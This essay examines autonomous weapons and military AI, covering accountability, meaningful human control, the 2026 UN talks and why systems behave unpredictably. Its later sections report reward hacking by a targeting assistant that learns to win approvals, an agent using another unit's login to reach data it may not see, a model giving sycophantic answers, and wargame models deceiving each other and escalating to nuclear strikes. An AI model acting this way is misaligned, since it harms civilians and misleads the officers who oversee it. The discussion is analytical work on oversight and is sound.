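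Executing a decision is a different job from informing one, and American missile crews execute. Two officers check that a launch order is authentic and must act together to launch. They don't assess the target or whether the war is wise. These checks guard against a forged order, a malfunction and a rogue colleague, and they require authentication codes, training and officers who are independent of each other. The weapons must also work when the president orders their use, and a crew free to reject any order it disliked would undermine that requirement.

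The people who inform the decision need much more. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars did not confirm the attack. Petrov had technical knowledge, a second source and permission to report his own conclusion. An officer who knew only how to pass on the satellite's warning would also have met a requirement for a human in the loop.

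Human control of launch still doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a president may have only minutes to decide and may be badly informed or wrong. The commitment mainly ensures that a machine's error can't start a nuclear war unless a person acts on it. That matters a great deal when one mistake could kill millions, but it would be a strange reason to require human approval of every shot at an incoming missile, where delay can let the missile sink the ship and a wasted round does little harm.

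### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Nobody ordered it to, and no component has failed. Sparrow asks who deserves the blame and considers three candidates:

1. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. Once a machine learns and chooses for itself, they also cannot foresee or control all its choices.
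2. The commander sent it on the mission, but its choice of target did not follow from the commander's orders.
3. The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can really punish it.

Sparrow holds that waging war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so using an autonomous weapon is wrong if no one can be. He compares using such a weapon to sending child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully and understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

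The standard military reply, which Horowitz also gives, is that the commander who authorises a mission is accountable for the result. This establishes who must answer questions afterwards, but whether blaming that person is fair depends largely on what they could have known. If tests showed that Example A mistakes one tractor in fifty for an armoured vehicle and the commander launched it over farmland at harvest time, the commander took a known risk and can answer for it. If the munition passed every test and then attacked ambulances for a reason nobody could have discovered, the case looks much more like Sparrow's. Better testing and honest disclosure therefore reduce the gap but don't eliminate it.

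Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept Sparrow's general approach to just war but deny that responsibility is the crucial issue. They ask instead whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and argue that some autonomous weapons could. Governments would then have a duty to regulate how engineers design and build them. Their argument moves much of the moral burden from the operator to the people who decide how many failures are acceptable. It will satisfy a buyer who wants to know what to demand of the weapon, but perhaps not a bereaved family who want to know who is to blame.

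The law fills part of the gap. A state answers for violations by its armed forces even if no individual has committed a crime or can be convicted of one, so victims may still have a claim. Individual criminal guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent, although some courts have accepted recklessness. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in a joint statement in August 2026 that without specific rules on autonomous weapons, responsibility for errors and breaches would become harder to establish.

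Requiring an officer's approval doesn't solve Sparrow's problem either. An officer who reasonably trusts Example B and approves a strike on a family's house may be no more to blame than the commander who reasonably trusted Example A.

### The moral crumple zone

That officer may take the blame anyway. The American researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people behind it by putting the blame on the nearest operator. Elish and Tim Hwang also described a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame without having had any real power over the result. Crootof and colleagues explain that a person with real authority can also become a crumple zone if blaming them shields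 the designers and buyers.

In August 2017, in a case that involved no AI, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let different helmsmen take over the steering without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, although he later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. According to the ProPublica investigation that Crootof and colleagues cite, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version.

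The captain made a choice, and captains traditionally answer for their ships. But the Navy was unlikely to prevent the next collision by punishing him, because the misleading screen would still be there.

Crootof and colleagues offer a usable test, under which a person may legitimately bear responsibility if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Example B's officer has the power but, at 2.4 minutes a target, is short of time and probably of information. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computer science paper, similarly argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. If an army can't give its approving officers what the test requires, it should record now who chose the workload, the screen and the acceptable error rate, because those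 people made the decisions that mattered.

### Respect for the people targeted

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers and someone always took responsibility. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that lawful killing requires a person to deliberate about the case, much as a court must before it punishes, and that states may not delegate that deliberation to an automated process. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued similarly in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He thought that machines, having neither morality nor mortality, should not hold the power of life and death over people, and that a person should decide to take a life and feel the weight of having done so.

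The ICRC makes a related objection to weapons that target people. One of its experts said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

Critics reply that modern war rarely gives its victims this sort of attention. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away does not consider the men in it as individuals. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that autonomous weapons violate dignity more than other weapons do. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, warned fellow campaigners in 2019 against relying on dignity alone, partly because people understand the word in so many ways. If an autonomous weapon would kill 5 civilians where a human-controlled one would kill 15, it is also hard to argue that the ten additional deaths showed respect for the people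 killed.

Defenders can answer that the gunner at least chose the trench, while the user of an autonomous weapon lets software choose the victims. This difference is real, but it doesn't determine how much human attention is enough. Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of the dignity argument. In the strong version, a human's presence alone makes a decision more humane. An officer who approved every nomination without reading it would then be showing respect, which few of its supporters can want. In the weaker version, the human shows respect by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances. This version is more plausible, but it largely turns dignity into a reason for taking the other purposes seriously.

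The two invented systems also make it harder to separate weapons that target people from weapons that target things. Example A attacks armoured vehicles, which have crews inside, whereas air defences attack incoming missiles, which, as Crootof and colleagues remark, have no dignity to offend. Example B turns people into entries on a list of 200 while keeping a human in the loop for each one. Anyone who objects to treating people as data has at least as much reason to worry about Example B as about Example A.

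### Control or judgment

Campaigners have gathered many of these concerns into the phrase "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, gave it a fairly exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
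- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A commander who launches Example A has reason to spare a crew that is surrendering. If the software recognises only the shape of the vehicle, it will attack anyway, and tracking fails. Tracking also fails if the situation later changes in a way that no sensor or person can detect. The army could improve the software or restrict the munition to times and places where surrender is very unlikely. Tracing fails if the engineers know nothing of the battlefield and the commander has never learned how the software fails. Training one person to understand enough about both the software and the battlefield would fix this.

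Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, and an approval doesn't necessarily satisfy them. If Example B's officer approves everything, the strikes follow the assistant's output rather than the officer's reasons. But the account doesn't specify how many of the relevant reasons a system must respond to, or whose reasons take priority when a designer, a commander and a legislature disagree. A buyer can therefore use it to find good questions for a design review, but not to decide whether a system passes.

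American officials prefer the term "judgment", which Horowitz says can be complete when the weapon leaves its launcher. He describes a future missile, fired where radio links don't work, whose software finds and attacks an aircraft and which cannot be recalled. Requiring continuous control would rule out this missile, along with existing radar-guided missiles that few people regard as unlawful. Requiring approval for each shot would also prevent a crew from using the Phalanx's automatic mode when they most need it.

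Horowitz writes that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons performing well without weakening accountability. Ships and aircraft are easier to identify than individual people, and he considers an autonomous tank among the hardest systems to build and test. So the case against per-strike approval is strong over open sea and much weaker in a town, where the facts behind a launch decision can change in seconds. That case also concerns weapons, whereas an officer who uses Example B has no missile already in flight and no jammed link, and usually has less excuse for hurrying.

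DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees with Horowitz that the Pentagon should drop the language of loops, but he would replace it with "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has resisted. He objects that a person's place in relation to the loop depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. He says the language of loops also sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement and draws attention away from earlier human decisions. The Pentagon could establish meaningful human control by various means and at different stages of development and use, and he argues that its existing practice already amounts to such a standard, though a disjointed one.

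On that reading, control and judgment are similar, because both allow a decision well before the strike. The larger difference is that DiNapoli's standard would cover developing targets as well as selecting and engaging them. He sees a regulatory gap in how the Pentagon governs AI at that early stage. His proposal would therefore cover Example B, which Directive 3000.09 does not. A buyer could adopt this wider scope whether the government prefers the word "control" or "judgment".

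### The UN talks

States have argued over these words for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Before the review conference of November 2026, the treaty's group of governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but not on whether it should be binding.

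The ICRC wanted the conference to start negotiating a new protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. ICRC official Cordula Droege stressed that the aim was not to ban all autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban weapons that target people and any that humans cannot meaningfully control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it and Amnesty International asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate. They fear that armies will make these weapons part of their practice before any limits exist, and that a few states will keep using the consensus rule to block progress.

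Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. On 21 November the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called this wording watered down.

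According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the mandate allows the experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, therefore thinks a treaty is still possible. But the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028, and some observers and former officers want states to consider a process outside the convention. Such a process could produce stronger rules faster, although the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

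The existing law of armed conflict governs autonomous weapons, and no dedicated treaty yet requires a person to approve each strike. A munition like Example A could still be in service when the experts report. If states then adopted the ICRC's proposals, its maker could argue that it targets vehicles, not people, but its owner would also have to show that users can predict what it will do.

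## Diagnosing how a system is hard to predict

A system is predictable to the extent that someone can say in advance what it will do, where and with what effects. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how predictable an AI weapon needs to be in a given use and how to ensure that it is. The study distinguishes predictability from understandability, which concerns whether the system acts for reasons a person can follow.

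*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) takes from that study the point that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable. How well people can anticipate a system depends on how well they understand it and on where they use it. A commander therefore learns very little from a certificate that only labels a munition "predictable". The certificate needs to specify the terrain, the likely enemy and the operators' training.

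Later work has made the idea easier to apply. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they apply it to correct outcomes as well as mistakes. Example A, for instance, might find a real tank parked against an occupied farmhouse when the commander expected tanks only in open fields. The software has made no error, but the commander never weighed the lives of the people in the house. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that people don't always need to anticipate everything a system does. A commander doesn't need to know Example A's exact flight path, but does need to know what kinds of object it will attack.

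Predictability is also different from reliability. Suppose one version of Example A attacks the wrong thing 2 per cent of the time in every season and terrain, while a second does so 0.1 per cent of the time in the desert and has never flown anywhere else. The second is more reliable in the desert, but a commander planning a mission in a forest can predict only the first version's error rate, and can use it to decide whether the mission justifies the risk.

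People can predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. An operator who has watched a recogniser fail at dusk fifty times can predict the next failure without knowing its cause. But engineers who wrote every rule in a drone swarm may be unable to predict where it will go. An explanation is most valuable when it lets people predict behaviour in untested conditions, though Kwik (2025) warns in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that the tools that produce such explanations can be wrong or misleading.

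Whoever launches Example A accepts some uncertainty by choosing a square of ground and a half-hour window instead of a particular vehicle. It is much more worrying if the commander doesn't know what else the software might mistake for an armoured vehicle.

### A tenth of use can produce most of the errors

Suppose testers fly Example A in clear summer weather and find that it strikes the wrong target in 0.1 per cent of attacks. The army then uses it all year. One attack in ten takes place over snow, which nobody tested, and there the rate is 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) The overall rate is an average, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

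(0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.10 × 5%) = 0.09% + 0.50% = 0.59%

That is about six times the rate in the test report. In 1,000 attacks, the 900 in clear weather produce about one wrong strike and the 100 over snow produce five.

Improving the software in the conditions where it already works would barely help. Removing every clear-weather error would only lower the overall rate to 0.50 per cent. An operating limit that cut attacks over snow from 10 per cent of the total to 1 per cent would lower it to about 0.15 per cent without any work by the engineers, but the army would give up most of its winter attacks.

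The average can mislead too, because no commander faces a risk of 0.59 per cent. The risk is 0.1 per cent on a clear day and 5 per cent over snow, and a commander about to launch over snow needs to know the higher figure. To calculate the average, the army needs to know how often its forces will meet the untested condition and how the weapon behaves there, and the test report contains neither number. Planners can estimate how often it will snow, but the army can only find the error rate by testing in snow, and establishing a low rate takes many tests.

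### New conditions and deliberate deception

As the snow example shows, the most familiar source of unpredictability is use in conditions unlike the training data. UNIDIR told the UN in 2025 that poor, scarce or biased data can cause military AI to produce unpredictable and potentially harmful results. A recogniser learns whatever patterns separate its training examples, which may not be the patterns a person would use. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a cat. People still saw a cat, but image classifiers labelled it an elephant. He also mentions a Tesla that failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. Such systems can work well for a long time and then fail abruptly on something that looks harmless to a human.

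Kwik's hypothetical military case shows how a careful review may miss a failure. An army tests its autonomous drones against the traditional clothing of the region where it will use them, and they pass. In the field, the drones kill several civilians because the pattern on the clothes triggers a misclassification when seen from one particular angle, which the reviewers had not considered.

Anyone diagnosing this kind of unpredictability can start by comparing the training and test data with the intended use in terms of seasons, times of day, viewing angles, local vehicles and local dress. The comparison will expose obvious gaps, such as a lack of snow, but it won't expose every missing combination of conditions. Armies usually can't simplify the surroundings the way builders of self-driving cars do with clear road signs, though Kwik notes that some settings, such as underwater, are already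 less cluttered.

An enemy makes this worse by deliberately looking for the gaps. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers fooled a recognition program into calling an apple an iPod by sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on it. The article suggests that a robot clearing a street of explosives might overlook an obvious bomb labelled "soccer ball".

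Deception adds errors and can also change how often a system meets conditions it was not tested in. Snow falls on 10 per cent of attacks because of the climate, but an enemy who learns that Example A fails against a certain paint scheme can put it on every vehicle. The untested condition might then make up 80 per cent of use. Kwik points out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender must already know of that weakness to guard against it. Training a system on deceptive inputs helps, but cannot make it completely secure. A buyer should therefore distrust any single error rate from tests in which nobody tried to fool the weapon.

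### Interaction and change

Some unpredictable behaviour appears only when components or systems interact. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, both among a weapon's own components and between the weapon and other systems, can produce unintended feedback loops. Swarms are the clearest case, because each drone may follow a few simple rules while the group behaves in ways that are very hard to calculate from those rules. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accidents" for disasters in which no one does anything wrong.

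The two invented systems could fail together. A surveillance drone mistakes a row of combine harvesters for armoured vehicles and files a report. Example B reads the report correctly and nominates the area. A commander who now believes the area contains enemy armour launches Example A, whose software makes the same mistake because it learned from similar pictures. Tests of each system by itself might show acceptable error rates. To find this weakness, someone has to list every system that feeds information into another and check whether any of them share data, sensors or suppliers. Adding backups doesn't always solve the problem. Spazian and colleagues found that extra layers can make the whole more complex or weaken the operator's oversight.

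A system can also become unpredictable when it changes. The supplier may update it, or it may keep learning while in use, which engineers call online learning. Spam filters do this to keep up with new tricks, and an army facing an inventive enemy would like its weapons to do the same. Freezing the software makes it easier to predict but leaves it unable to adapt when the enemy does. Kwik describes this trade-off and also thinks people often overstate the danger from small changes, since adjusting a few of a model's internal numbers doesn't fundamentally alter its behaviour.

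In practice, the diagnosis has to establish who would notice a change in behaviour. If Example B's supplier replaces the language model overnight, the officers on the next shift may see the same screen and the same layout of nominations. Unless someone runs a fixed set of old reports through each new version, the change will first become visible in the strikes. Whether the change also requires fresh approval is a legal and administrative question, but nobody can raise it without knowing about the change.

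### Open-ended instructions

Example A takes in pictures and either attacks or keeps searching. Example B takes in anything an officer can type, which makes it much more useful but means testers can try only a tiny fraction of what officers will ask.

In Kwik's other invented case, officers use a very similar system, a language model that helps analyse targets. It performs well in tests and early deployments, but after a month a charity reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. The officers, who were under pressure, had phrased their requests urgently, and the model had responded by favouring speed over accuracy, which shocked its engineers. Kwik classes this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adapt their answers to what the user seems to want. He suggests that simulating a stressful operation might have revealed the problem, but doesn't promise that it would,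 because testers who know they are in an exercise may write differently from officers in a war.

A request can also contain an assumption. If an officer types "find the three command posts in this district", Example B may return three buildings even if the reports support only one. Testers diagnosing a general-purpose model should therefore start from what its users will type, including when they are tired, hurried or already sure of the answer. They should reword the same request and check whether the list of targets changes. If it does, the system's behaviour depends partly on the wording of requests, which no requirement covers.

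### Goals pursued in unintended ways

Engineers train many systems by rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want. Suppose Example B's supplier rewards the assistant whenever an officer approves a nomination. Approval is a reasonable sign of a good nomination, but a persuasive summary can also get a bad one approved. Training may then make the assistant better at persuading officers without making it more accurate, even as every figure on the supplier's chart goes up.

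A related fault is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other settings. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note that a recent set of warning signs for loss of control includes this fault. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose control to AI that is far from superhuman. On that definition, an army whose targeting assistant optimises for approvals has already lost some control of its targeting, even though an officer still signs off on every strike.

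The fault matters more when software can act as well as advise. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, so an agent with the wrong goal may do things nobody authorised. The warning signs Chin and colleagues cite also include deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. For example, an agent built to find targets might use another unit's login to search intelligence it isn't cleared to see, because more reports let it nominate more targets.

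Some AI developers address this danger in their safety policies. According to Chin and colleagues, Google DeepMind's policy covers models that could undermine human control, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception. A policy doesn't show how often agents exceed their permissions. A military buyer should therefore find out which databases, networks and weapons an agent could reach if it ignored its instructions, since that access limits how much harm unexpected behaviour could do.

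### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) discusses two of these experiments. In one, published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models deceived each other without being told to. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and some games ended in strategic nuclear attack.

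The other is a 2024 Stanford wargame in which the same model controlled every country in a given run. All five models tested showed patterns of escalation that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons.

Küsters and Conradie accept that models may behave differently in live operations, and no general was there to overrule the simulated leaders, so the results do not show that a model in a real headquarters would start a nuclear war. A model that never backs down is also quite predictable in that respect. Payne's result on threats is more troubling for a buyer. Deterrence theory holds that when both sides make credible threats, each has good reason to hold back, but in his simulations high credibility on both sides sped up escalation. A planner who used the theory to predict how these models would behave would have been wrong, especially in the situation where the theory is supposed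 to be most reassuring.

Both experiments are therefore good reasons to test an advisory model in the kind of crisis where its advice would matter, because good performance at summarising reports is no evidence that it will show restraint.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has argued since May 2021 that states should expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, and its *Autonomous weapons* gives their indiscriminate effects as a main reason. It repeated the call after the Geneva conference of November 2026 and, Anews reported, urged governments to act on a UN resolution in which 163 states had asked for negotiations. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the ICRC contrasted such weapons with a bullet, which flies along a predictable path.

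The legal argument builds on two existing bans. The first covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The second covers indiscriminate attacks, which Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I defines to include attacks whose effects cannot be limited in that way. The first ban depends on whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances, and the second on how they use it in a particular attack. Example A might be a lawful weapon, suited to open desert where only armies move, but a commander who sent it over a market town might still be making an indiscriminate attack.

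The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies these bans to AI. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, they cannot aim it, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing". It is most concerned about weapons whose learning changes their behaviour after an attack has begun, and about complex swarms. People can describe how such systems will behave only in probabilities that depend on the conditions they expect, so the ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could anticipate the effects. It concludes that these weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

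The argument is persuasive when nobody knows the probabilities, but less so when they are known. Artillery officers cannot say where each shell will land, but they know how widely a salvo will scatter and can keep it away from a village. A recogniser whose inner workings nobody can explain, but whose error rate holds steady within strict operating limits, is more like that salvo than like blind fire. If a weapon must be explainable as well as predictable, many systems that use neural networks would fail that test, however well they performed. The ICRC's formula covers effects that people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, but it gives no threshold. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) lists as an open question whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

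The paper also leaves out decision-support systems. Example B could be far less predictable than Example A, and the proposed ban would still not cover it.

### Soldiers and older weapons are unpredictable too

*Known Unknowns* (UNIDIR, 2021) deals with failures of autonomous systems that people can be sure will happen but cannot specify in advance. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that soldiers also panic, take revenge and misread maps, that shells fall short, and that the law has always tolerated honest mistakes. They think it would be odd to demand more certainty from software than armies have ever had from soldiers. Holland Michel, announcing the study before it was published, agreed that all complex weapons fail but called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

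Whether the reply works depends more on how the two kinds of mistake are distributed, how far they can spread and what happens afterwards than on how often they occur.

**Do all the copies fail together?** Suppose an army launches 100 munitions at once, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, it should expect about one wrong attack per launch, and ten or more in fewer than one launch in a million. If all 100 share a flaw, and the conditions that trigger it arise in 1 per cent of launches, the average is the same, but usually nothing goes wrong and one launch in a hundred produces 100 wrong attacks. Soldiers can also fail together, after a false briefing or an unlawful order, but unlike identical munitions they differ from each other, so one of them may notice or refuse. In Kwik's drone case, several platoons in the same region report the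 same kind of killing.

**Is there a limit to the damage?** Example A does fairly well here because its single warhead can produce at most one wrong strike per launch, though a swarm of 500 could produce many more. Example B isn't confined to a square and can nominate any address in the intelligence, 200 times a shift. Older weapons don't always pass this test either. The ICRC regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and a mine can stay active for years and be set off by anyone who steps on it. Governments first tried to restrict anti-personnel mines, and many later banned them. This history weakens the argument that the unpredictability of older weapons excuses that of newer ones.

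**Does anyone learn from the mistake?** A soldier who shoots the wrong person can describe what he saw, and his unit can change its drills. Example A destroys itself in the attack, along with any record it hasn't already transmitted. Frozen software will also repeat a mistake until someone corrects it. But a correction can reach every copy within hours, faster than any army can retrain its soldiers, so software could be better than soldiers at not repeating mistakes if its owners look for errors and report them quickly. Kwik bases his whole proposal on learning from mistakes. He accepts that the first accident may be unavoidable and argues that armies should do everything feasible to prevent the next. In his targeting case, a charity's investigators found the pattern, which the army had missed.

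Learning from incidents also affects who can fairly be blamed. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox in which it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically foresee, even though everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail somehow. The first platoon commander whose drone reacts to a pattern on a coat can reasonably say that the failure was unforeseeable. That excuse is much weaker for the fourth commander, if the first three incidents were reported, and for the headquarters that failed to pass the reports on.

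The comparison with humans is a good defence of a weapon like the Phalanx, which guards a single ship while a crew watches, but it works poorly for a targeting assistant that one supplier can change overnight for every headquarters.

### Which purposes each source threatens

Which rule is at risk depends on why the system is unpredictable. Training gaps undermine tests, for example, while an unnoticed update can leave the tests sound but irrelevant to the version in use. The table links each source of unpredictability to the purposes of the procurement rules and human decisions that it threatens most.

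| Source of unpredictability | Purposes it threatens most | How |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions unlike the training data | Independent evidence from realistic tests; the commander's legal judgement before launch | The tested error rate does not apply to the place of use |
| Deliberate deception | Protecting one's own troops; catching errors | The enemy creates the conditions in which the software fails, and may fool the operator's sensors too |
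| Interaction between systems | Keeping force under command and preventing escalation; giving someone to hold responsible | Each system passes its own tests, and no single person oversees the combination |
| Updates and learning | Fielding what testers tested; accurate reports to the legislature | The approved version is no longer the one in use |
| Open-ended instructions | Buying what forces need; catching errors | Nobody can list the requests in advance, and the wording of a request can change the targets |
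| Goals pursued in unintended ways | Stopping the seller from grading itself; keeping force under command; public and allied trust | Scores improve while the system does something its owners did not want |

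## Deciding whether to follow, replace or tighten a rule

An official may understand a rule's purpose and how an unpredictable system threatens it, and still not know whether to follow the rule as written. Suppose an army requires a new safety review whenever a munition's part number changes. If the maker of Example A switches paint suppliers and changes the part number, the army must hold a review that will find nothing. But the army would not have to review the munition after its recognition software was retrained under the same part number, even though it might now attack vehicles it used to ignore.

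The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why a rule's wording can fail to match its purpose in this way. People who make a rule replace their purpose with a generalisation that is easier to apply. A restaurant owner who wants to stop animals annoying the customers might put up a sign banning dogs. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it doesn't keep out a screeching parrot. The owner could ban "annoying animals", but then the waiters would have to judge each animal, and they might judge badly or let in their friends' dogs. For Schauer, a generalisation works as a rule only if people follow it even in some cases where it doesn't serve its purpose.

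### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about such cases in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to roller skates or toy cars, so a judge has to settle those cases by considering what the rule ought to achieve.

Fuller replied with an example in which local patriots want to mount a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is surely a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that whoever wrote the rule wanted to keep out a monument. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell what a rule covers, even in an apparently easy case, without asking what it is for. He also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. As worded, it is broken by a man who nods off upright while waiting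 for a late train, but not by one who has settled down with a blanket and pillow and hasn't fallen asleep yet.

Schauer replies to Fuller that the truck is a vehicle and that the wording is clear but gives a bad result. Whether an official may depart from the wording depends on the official's authority.

Both kinds of case come up in procurement. If a supplier replaces the language model in Example B, people may disagree about whether this is a "material change". As with the roller skates, they can settle the question by looking at the rule's purpose, which here is the purpose of retesting. The new model may nominate different buildings, so the change is material. The new paint on Example A is more like the truck, because the rule clearly applies. An engineer who skips the review because it seems pointless is breaking the rule rather than interpreting it. Someone with the power to waive the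 review has to decide whether it can be skipped.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure keeps these questions apart:

1. **Name the purpose.** If the rule has several purposes, list them all, because a substitute may serve one and lose another.
2. **Check the rule's assumption.** Ask whether what the rule takes for granted, such as a frozen product or a working radio link, is true of this system.
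3. **Choose.** If the assumption holds, follow the rule. If it fails but the rule still does some good, follow the rule and add a safeguard for what it misses. If following it would do no good, or would do harm, propose a substitute safeguard.
4. **Send any substitute to an outside judge.** Someone who gains nothing from the programme's success, and who has the power to refuse, must find the substitute at least as good as the rule. Additions don't need this step.
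5. **Record the reasons and set an expiry date.** The record should name the purpose, the evidence, the version of the system and the person who agreed. Permission should lapse on the date set or at the next material change, whichever comes first.

Officials can't use this procedure to replace a statutory requirement, such as the test director's report before a major programme enters full production, unless the statute allows exceptions.

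Suppose an army requires every loitering munition to carry a radio link so that an operator can abort the attack, mainly to spare civilians who arrive after launch. The policy assumes that the link works, but the enemy jams it. The makers of Example A propose to drop the link and cut the search from 30 minutes to 10. If civilian vehicles enter the square at an average of six an hour, the shorter search would reduce the average number arriving during the search from three to one.

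The link is better only if it would save more than two-thirds of them. If it gets through the jamming 80 per cent of the time, and the operator notices a civilian vehicle in time in 75 per cent of those cases, it saves 60 per cent, slightly fewer than the shorter search. (All these figures are invented.) The programme has an incentive to underestimate the link, so independent testers should measure its performance. They should also consider that the link lets headquarters recall the munition if a ceasefire begins, which a shorter search only partly replaces. The army could keep the link and also shorten the search, if it can accept the extra weight and the risk of intruders.

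### What unpredictability changes

Unpredictability weakens the evidence that a substitute works. Suppose the makers of Example A want to replace winter trials with a simulator that has closely matched the munition's real flights all summer. If the engineers based the simulator's snow on the same sort of pictures that trained the recogniser, the simulator and the training pictures may both leave out whatever causes the errors. The evidence for the simulator is then weakest in winter conditions, where it would replace real tests.

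The programme also chooses which substitute to propose. If its staff consider ten possibilities and have only rough evidence about each, the one that looks best probably looks better than it is. The rougher the evidence, the larger this error tends to be. Nobody picked the existing rule from a list drawn up to suit this programme, so it isn't overrated in the same way.

Unpredictability can also weaken the evidence for the rule, since a winter trial covers only a few kinds of snow. But the trial puts the real munition over real snow, which can surprise the engineers in ways they didn't think to program. The case for keeping a rule is much weaker if it has no such advantage and its only support is a long record with older equipment.

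The opposite problem arises when people can obey a rule without achieving its purpose. An officer who used the same targeting tool for months might learn where it goes wrong. But Example B's mistakes vary with the wording of requests and with each new model, so what the officer learned in March may be misleading in April. The army still gets a signature for every target but very little error-checking. Dropping the approval requirement would make things worse, because the officer would also lose the power to refuse. A better response is to keep the requirement and add others, such as a cap on the number of nominations and a second source for each.

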